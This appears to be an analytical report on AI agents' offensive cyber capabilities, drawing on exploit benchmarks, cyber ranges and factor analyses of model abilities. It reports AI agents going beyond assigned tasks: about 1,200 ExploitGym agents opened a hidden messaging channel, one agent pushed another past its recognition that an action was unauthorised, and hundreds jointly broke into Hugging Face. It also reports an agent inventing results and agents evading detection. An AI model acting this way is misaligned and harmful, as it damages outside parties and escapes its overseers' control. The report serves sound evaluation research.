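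The two leading models had different strengths. In the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three areas, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. The models had only 91 successfully completed tasks in common. However, the research institute Epoch AI finds Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and thinks older tests hid the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

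Some low scores on ExploitGym probably reflect poor judgement more than poor exploit writing. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was unexploitable. Some of these triage decisions may have been right, since not every flaw in the benchmark has a known exploit. Persistence also mattered. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well beyond the second hour.

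Other attempts that counted as failures would still have been useful to a real attacker. Mythos Preview read the secret file in 226 tasks, but 69 of those attempts did not count because it had used a different flaw from the one in the task. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of 210. Often the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. In a few cases it decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for new ones.

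### What developers report about their own models

Both benchmarks start from a flaw that somebody else found. The main evidence on how well AI finds flaws comes from AI developers, who choose what to publish and often can't reveal details until the software's makers have issued a fix.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had Mythos Preview search widely used software, telling it little more than to find a vulnerability. Its best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The faulty code, which processed acknowledgements of network data, could crash the machine only if one number was both below a lower limit and above a higher one. Both comparisons could come out true, despite the apparent contradiction, because OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting them in a fixed number of bits, and a value far enough away made the result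 wrap round. Mythos Preview also found that a missing check elsewhere would let an attacker send such a value.

The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the $20,000 is the fairer figure to compare with the cost of a human team.

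Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also did well at triage. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This is good evidence that it can rate severity, but most of the flaws were errors in handling memory, and an automatic tool can confirm that those errors really occur. An agent that looks for flaws in a program's logic has no such tool to check its findings.

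The largest change from Opus 4.6 was in writing exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox flaws that the older model had failed to exploit. Anthropic employees with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. It sometimes failed, though. For example, it found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not produce a working exploit for it.

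Later models have gone further. The aggregator LLM Stats lists a self-reported ExploitBench score of 0.78 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the benchmark's flaws or their solutions during training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered along the way. OpenAI also says that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. All these Astra results come from a version with special access to its cyber abilities, and the default version is more restricted.

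An outside test found more mixed results. The security-testing company Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI on 226 challenges involving real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty group, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the browser, unless the two companies define "hardened" differently.

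Irregular's difficulty groups also suggest that a difficulty scale borrowed from elsewhere may not fit AI models. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with rated difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. Some of this may be chance, but you couldn't tell from these success rates alone which challenges Irregular had expected to be easy.

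### The claim that small models can do much the same

Within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models that anyone can download could already do much of the same analysis. He isolated the functions containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and asked various models to assess them. All eight models found the flaw that Anthropic had showcased in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

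Fort also claimed that no model is best at security in general, because the rankings change from task to task. He tested models on harmless database code that looks vulnerable, on the patched FreeBSD function, and on the OpenBSD flaw, for which he graded the answers from A to F.

| Model | Recognises the harmless database code | Recognises the fixed FreeBSD code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
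|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | No | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | No | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | In 3 of 4 runs | 2 of 3 | F |

The rankings change, but each column is based on one piece of code and a handful of runs, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could explain much of the change. The reversal between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks is better evidence that rankings change.

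The table's column on fixed code weakens Fort's case more than anyone else's. He added it after a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. All six models in the table had found the original flaw in all three runs. But Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version every time, and a model that labels all code vulnerable would have got the same results on this function. Fort accepts that most of these models raise too many false alarms, and concludes that they need a good system around them to catch errors.

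False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags a third of the sound functions produces 3,330 false alarms, so someone has to check 334 reports for every real flaw.

Fort's tests also left out the search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes an attempt to include it by giving several models an entire file and asking for vulnerabilities. None of the three leading commercial models or the two open ones found the two Mythos Preview flaws in the test without very revealing hints. Fort showed his models the right function, which is a large hint in itself, and he says his results are an upper bound on what the same models would do in an unaided search. But Anthropic's find in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs. A model that misses a flaw on one reading of a file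 might still catch it on one of a thousand, so Semgrep's result doesn't prove that the cheaper models can't find it.

Fort's stronger reply is that a well-designed system can narrow the search by ranking files and passing the functions likely to be vulnerable to a cheap model. He has some evidence from AISLE, where he is the founder and chief scientist. The company runs such a system, and he credits it with finding more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities. He used several suppliers' models and found that none was consistently best. But this shows what a model can do when combined with a company's software and security expertise, and AISLE has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Anthropic has the opposite interest, and Semgrep is also in the security business.

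Little of this evidence concerns exploit writing. Fort asked models to explain how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave sensible plans, but he did not let them write or run any code. He acknowledges that the most inventive part of Anthropic's exploit may need a model like Mythos Preview.

### Which of these skills are expert

Neither Lee and Brumley nor Wang and colleagues report how people do on the same tasks, so calling a model "expert" has to rest on looser comparisons. For exploit writing, these are quite strong. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw like those in ExploitBench, even when the flaw is already public. Lee, who develops such exploits himself, and another specialist had discussed one possible approach and dismissed it as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview carried it out cleanly. It is fair to call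 that expert work by the standard of professional browser researchers, although in the main test the same model failed to run its own code on 23 of the 41 flaws.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed despite reading the same code for years, but they had not necessarily spent $20,000 of effort looking for that kind of mistake. Its output resembles that of a well-funded team, although most of its individual attempts find nothing important. In triage, the best evidence suggests that Mythos Preview is close to professional reviewers on memory errors. Several small models did worse than Fort expects of a junior analyst, because they failed to recognise that the database code was harmless. The leading models now routinely trigger known flaws, but this never required much expertise.

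Finding and exploiting new flaws is only the technical half of tier IV, and agents have done it under very forgiving conditions. They usually have the source code, and in ExploitGym they can also ask for a fresh copy of the target. Lee and Brumley say they do not test whether an exploit works on a slightly different version, gets past security software or gives the attacker lasting access.

A model can get better at exploits without getting better at stealth. In Irregular's shorter exercises, average success in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra, while success at evading detection only rose from 51% to 52%. Even so, agents may be capable of the rest of an intrusion. OpenAI says that agents working on ExploitGym went beyond their assigned tasks and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Testers measure these later steps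 with cyber ranges, including AgentCyberRange and those of the UK AI Security Institute, where the agent has to keep going after its first exploit succeeds.

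## Long operations, coordination and recovery from errors

After its first exploit succeeds, an intruder still needs several abilities to reach the operation's goal. It has to keep to a plan over hundreds of actions, remembering the goal and what it has already tried. It has to coordinate several things at once, such as footholds on different machines or multiple agents working on the same target. It must also recover from errors by noticing when a step has failed and finding another way to do it.

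The agent in the file-transfer example was bad at keeping a plan and at recovering from errors. It never had a second foothold, so the example gives no evidence about coordination.

An agent can also follow a plan without noticing that the plan is based on a mistake. For example, an agent that has made up a password and treats it as valid has no reason to look for a real one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the tactical work but overstated its findings and invented some results, so the human operators had to check them.

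Woodward and Rogoyski also summarise an assessment that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. The best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but none could complete all of it. They did much worse when they had to manage several processes at once, and the NCSC considered their activity noisy and fairly easy to detect. The assessment fairly summarised the case that AI agents fail at long operations, but part of it was out of date within weeks.

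### How small errors add up

Suppose an operation takes 32 steps, each step has a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ends the operation. The agent then finishes 0.95^32 of its attempts, or 19%. An agent that repairs some of its failures does much better. If p is the chance that a step succeeds at first and r is the share of failures that the agent repairs, its chance of getting past a step is

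p + (1 − p)r.

The table shows the effect for p = 0.95.

| Share of failures repaired | Chance of getting past a step | Finishes 32 steps | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Half | 97.5% | 44% | 8% |
| Four fifths | 99% | 72% | 37% |

Agents with the same completion rate can make very different numbers of mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on the first try and repairs nothing finishes 32 steps 72% of the time, just like the agent in the bottom row, but makes only a fifth as many mistakes. On a monitored network, every mistake gives the defenders a chance to notice the intruder, even if the agent repairs it a minute later.

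The calculation assumes that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the next. In real intrusions, both failures and successes can carry over. A wrong belief about the network can spoil ten steps in a row, while a password that works on one machine may open five others. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step right in 95% of its runs and every step wrong in the rest. Its average success per step would still be 95%, but it would finish 95% of its operations instead of 19%.

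### Two ranges without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to measure this kind of work. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with a planted 32-step route ending in data theft from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A run can use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the harness condenses the earlier part of the record to make such long runs possible. The harness therefore does some of the work of maintaining a plan.

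Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is only weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

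AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

The first Mythos Preview result allows a rough check on the step arithmetic. If the agent had faced the same risk of failure at every step, finishing 30% of runs would imply a 96.3% success rate per step and an average of about 18 steps per run. The actual average was 22. The seven unfinished runs averaged nearly 18 steps, compared with about 12 under a constant risk, so the agent seems to have failed later than that assumption predicts.

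Other models show the same pattern. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one of ten runs (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two finished 6 and 7 runs out of 10. The third column of the table gives the completion rate that a constant risk would produce for each average.

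| Model | Average steps | Completion rate expected from a constant risk | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than its average would suggest, most likely because the later steps are harder. The trade news site TechInformed notes that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The token limit may also contribute. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, so it might have finished some of its incomplete runs with a higher limit.

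Ten runs are weak evidence on their own, however. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Constant risks that produce those rates would give averages from 11 to 26 steps, so luck alone could explain an average of 22. The difference between 3 and 6 successes also does not establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better at "The Last Ones", since two equally good agents would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Its runs on "Cooling Tower", where the older version had never succeeded, also suggest that it was better but do not prove it. The four rows of the table are better evidence together than any one of them, but they all come from the same range, and one hard stretch near its end would affect every model.

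It is also unclear which ability the models lacked when they stopped. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a record doesn't show whether a model lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a plan. Planning, or something like it, may have been part of GLM-5.2's problem, because it matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of AISI's short, self-contained tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

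Duration alone was not the obstacle for Mythos Preview. The newer version solved all six of AISI's self-contained tasks that AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours each. It did so every time, within a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. "The Last Ones" takes longer, but it also requires the agent to switch between many machines and several kinds of work, and to use what it learns from one in the next.

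Kimi K3 is nearly the opposite of the agent in the file-transfer example. It failed to run its own code in all 41 of its attempts at browser exploits, but it once got through an entire company network. It could do this because the network contained a route of weaknesses planted for an attacker to find.

AISI's two ranges were forgiving in other ways. The agent began with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A failed run also cost little. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. An operator whose agent finishes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent runs. On a live network, however, defenders may notice the first failure and close the route for all later attempts.

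### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai, includes obstacles for the agent to overcome. It tested six agents on two tracks. The web track has 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities: 18 zero-days, 56 that were publicly known and 36 planted by the researchers. The agent receives only the application's address and has to find as many of the vulnerabilities as it can.

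The post-exploitation track has eight company-like networks with 156 machines. Only 43 lie on a route that an attacker could use, and the other 113 are decoys. The agent receives the address of an entry point, breaks in, and tries to take over as many machines as possible. Some machines restart from time to time, which cuts off an agent that has not prepared a way back in. Some networks run antivirus software, and some have an AI defender that reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. These features test recovery and stealth, which "The Last Ones" hardly tests.

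Each agent attempted every target three times. The table shows its average success rate and the share of targets it succeeded on at least once.

| Model and harness | Web, average | Web, at least once | Post-exploitation, average | Post-exploitation, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
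| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

If agents were experts at breaking in and beginners at everything afterwards, the web scores should be the higher ones. Instead, all six agents scored higher on post-exploitation, and GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high. (The Opus 4.7 figures for post-exploitation leave out 12 runs in which the model refused to go on.)

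The two tracks are not equally difficult, so the gap between their scores does not show that GPT-5.5 is a better operator than exploiter. The web score counts every flaw in an application, including ones the researchers hid deep inside it, while a real attacker often needs only one. GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% on the web track, but over its three attempts it found at least one listed flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. Liu and colleagues also report no human results that would make the two scores comparable.

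Results varied a good deal between attempts. Of the 31 web flaws that GPT-5.5 found, it found 14 in only one of three attempts. In one attempt on a network, it tried to take over a machine with a standard attack toolkit and failed. It evidently had the skill to succeed, because in another attempt it wrote its own exploit for the same machine and took it over.

Luck explains only part of the failures. If all the post-exploitation targets had been equally hard and the attempts independent, GPT-5.5's 31.7% success rate would have led it to succeed on 68% of them at least once in three attempts, but it did so on only 43.9%. It failed all three attempts on more than half of the targets, and more attempts on those would probably have helped little.

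Liu and colleagues read through failed runs to find out why the agents failed. The agents spent many of their steps on machines with no usable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would first have looked at what each machine was running and what it might lead to. The agents also gathered information poorly. In one network, the route led through a company wiki that contained a login for the company's source code repository. The agents broke into the wiki's server but did not search the wiki systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed this task in the same way.

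This second weakness is like that of a beginner who takes control of a machine and does not know what to do next, but GPT-5.5 did not always show it. In another network, it recovered an administrator's login from a database, used it to enter a second section of the network, and reached a third section from there. It failed only at the last machine, because it did not find the credentials it needed. Telling the agent more about the vulnerabilities in advance raised its overall success rate to 46.3%, so part of its difficulty was finding the route rather than following it.

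Against active defences, agents were better at recovering access than at avoiding detection. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they changed the file and soon regained access. But they also kept setting off decoy services meant to expose intruders and left warnings in the logs, which showed defenders where they were.

Each task had a two-hour limit, which makes these results harder to interpret as evidence about long operations. GLM-5.1's post-exploitation runs lasted 111 minutes on average, and even GPT-5.5's lasted 85, so many runs probably ended because they reached the limit. The limit is reasonable for comparing six agents with limited resources, but the results provide little evidence of what any of them could do in two days.

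### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

The best evidence on coordination comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

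The agents divided the work without instructions from people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents looking for exploits, some looking for credentials, and others concentrating on communication. Wijk and colleagues identified one agent that sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Its recipients often passed on parts of the work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task or telling others to hold off, which helped them share equipment.

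The agents did not always follow these conventions. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another group's traffic was blocking its queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause. Some agents also accepted goals from others too readily. One stopped because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

Even so, the group did well by an attacker's standards. Within about two days of first posting working credentials for Hugging Face, agents were running code on the company's servers and had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Unlike a practice range, the live company had no planted route for them to find. The intrusion lasted until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access.

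It is harder to say how much of this success came from coordination. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, partly because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. But the researchers could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and nobody ran the same number of agents in isolation for comparison. An internal model that OpenAI had not released did most of the work, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

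Running many agents can help even without clever organisation. Suppose a single agent searches for an exposed password in only 5% of its runs. Among 100 independent agents, the chance that at least one will search is 99.4%, and it can share any password it finds with the rest on a message board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. In AgentCyberRange, a lone agent that doesn't search a wiki loses that route for good. Adding copies of an agent can make up for a step it usually misses, as long as it takes that step in some runs.

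The agents were far better at persisting than at recovering from errors. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some had no solution. A human tester would eventually report that a task could not be done, but these agents carried on for days and broke into another company, which according to OpenAI did not improve their scores. An agent that never gives up will get past more obstacles, but it will also fail to notice the largest kind of mistake, which is working on the wrong thing.

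The group also depended on a few members. Many runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The lack of useful results may have contributed to the fall.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

By the end of 2026 the best agents could finish long operations much more reliably than Mythos Preview had in the spring. AISI had built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had helped review its defences. The range simulates a research company with separate office, management and research systems. Its machines have automatic protection, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the designers planted no attack route. The agent starts without a login and must gain administrative control of the research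 systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to a technical fault. These counts are much more informative than 3 out of 10, because an agent with a true completion rate of 70% would have only about a 1 in 70 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

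Small gains in reliability at each step can cause a sudden change in results on long operations. An agent that improves from 90% to 99% success per step goes from finishing 3% of 32-step operations to finishing 72%. A jump from no successes to nothing but successes therefore may not mean that the agent has gained a new ability.

AISI's observations suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. An agent that tests its hypotheses can drop the ones that fail, which the agent with the failed password did not do.

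GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions a solution in just over five hours, presumably the fastest. All of these successes would have counted as failures under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit.

Several things made the test easier than AISI had intended. A router misconfiguration let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. OpenAI's misuse safeguards were also disabled, which affects who could use the models this way but not what the models can do.

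At least the two Astra models can now complete long operations on a network like this. By July, the best models were already finishing 6 or 7 runs out of 10 on small, undefended networks with a planted route, though models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 still usually failed there. A company that relied on the NCSC's March assessment and expected any AI intruder to lose its way would have been wrong about the strongest ones by December. It might also have been overconfident about its own network, since the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, noted that "Zero Energy" may be more secure than many real networks.

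The older assessment holds up best where people are monitoring the network. "Zero Energy" had automatic protection but no security team to respond to the agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team." The little evidence available suggests that agents are weak at evading detection. The agents in AgentCyberRange were noisy, and in Irregular's exercises GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time. The Hugging Face intrusion is a partial exception, because the agents kept their access to a live company for a couple of days, though hundreds of them were attacking at once and stealth hardly seems to have been a priority.

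Very long operations remain largely untested. State intruders may work on a network for months, but the longest typical runs on "Zero Energy" lasted less than two days. An agent that stays on task for that long could still be detected in the third week, or lose its access when the company replaces a server. No run on these ranges lasted long enough to test for such failures.

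## Whether intrusion skills rise together

A single grade could still be useful for AI agents with uneven skills if those skills improve together. Suppose every new model that writes better exploits is also better at moving through networks and recovering from errors. One number would then rank the models correctly on each skill, and a defence that stopped one agent should also stop every agent ranked below it. A company could test its network against the strongest agent it could get and skip the weaker ones.

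Some results are consistent with intrusion skills rising together. AgentCyberRange ranks its six agents in the same order on web attacks and post-exploitation, except for a tie for fourth place on web attacks. Claude Mythos Preview is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 both at writing browser exploits and at getting through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, but a ranking can still be useful if it is wrong about some pairs of models.

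### The general factor

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among test scores.

To look for a general factor among AI models, an analyst starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more spread-out scores don't count for more, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Principal component analysis finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to 1. The share of the total variance that this component explains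 is its variance divided by the number of tests.

With two positively correlated tests, the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, where r is their correlation. The average scores on AgentCyberRange's two tracks have a correlation of 0.81, so the first component explains 91% of their variance. Even two unrelated tests would give 50%, though, and six agents are too few for a precise estimate.

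Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. In its simplest form, a model's rescaled score on test j is

λ_j g + u_j,

where g is the model's general ability, λ_j is the test's "loading" (how strongly the test depends on that ability), and u_j is the part of the score unrelated to the other tests. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If some group of tests correlates more strongly than the loadings predict, the analyst adds another factor. A common stopping rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the corresponding factors in random tables of the same size.

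### One factor or several

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. The second component was smaller and borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The remaining components looked like noise.

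Other researchers disagree about how many factors explain language models' abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) identified three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported a strong general factor, although a model with that factor alone fitted the data poorly. More recent results mostly favour one dominant factor, including those in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). The main exception is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers tests of how models handle harmful requests and whether they tell the truth.

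| Study | Data | Variance explained by the first factor | Factors supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Epoch AI | Scores behind its index | About half | 1, perhaps 2 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Answers to many benchmarks | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
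| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 models, 8 safety benchmarks | 47% | 3 |

These shares are only roughly comparable because the methods differ. The 75% and 79% figures also overlap, since both come from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* on AI evaluation attributes the conflicting results to studies that do not meet the preconditions for factor analysis, such as a wide enough range of tests.

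The safety benchmarks are evidence that scores need not share a strong general factor. Models that more often refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones, and truthfulness is almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. Stealth could be a similar exception among intrusion skills, because it often means doing less, such as scanning fewer machines.

Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts scores on a withheld benchmark. Zhu withheld each of the four benchmarks that cover professional work or long tasks with tools, one at a time, and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. For most purposes, then, one number would be nearly as good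 as three for predicting how these models compare on another benchmark of the same general kind.

### The effect of release dates

Much of the correlation may come from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and more practice reading, but shoe size doesn't predict who reads best within a single class.

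AI benchmarks can cover similarly wide spans of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between those in different categories, such as maths and coding. But Epoch warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because the sample was small, the true drop could be zero or more than twice as large.

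Correlations across several years of models overstate how well one number will help a tester choose between this month's best models, which are closer to each other in overall ability.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths.

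Few customers pay for stealth, so the two explanations give different forecasts for it. Under the deep explanation, stealth should improve along with exploit writing. In Irregular's exercises, GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation but hardly better at evading detection. This favours the contingent explanation, but the comparison covers only two models from one developer.

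No published factor analysis appears to cover the separate skills of an intrusion. The closest is *CWE-bench* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to eleven agents' results on 250 security tasks. The four strongest agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are too close together to rank with confidence. The model also assumes a single ability, so it produces one estimate per agent whether or not the agent's skills rise together. Because every agent made the same number of attempts at every task, the estimates follow the order of the average scores. Jo and Wilson argue more generally that any inference from a score to a capability relies on a theory of what the capability is.

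### Cyber time horizons

A cyber time horizon rates a model on a single scale of human working time. AISI calculates it from self-contained tasks in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, using timed attempts by experts for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. A model's horizon is the task length at which AISI estimates the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

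Each attempt can use at most 2.5 million tokens. This limit keeps results comparable over time, but it makes them understate what the newest models can do. Without the limit, these models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

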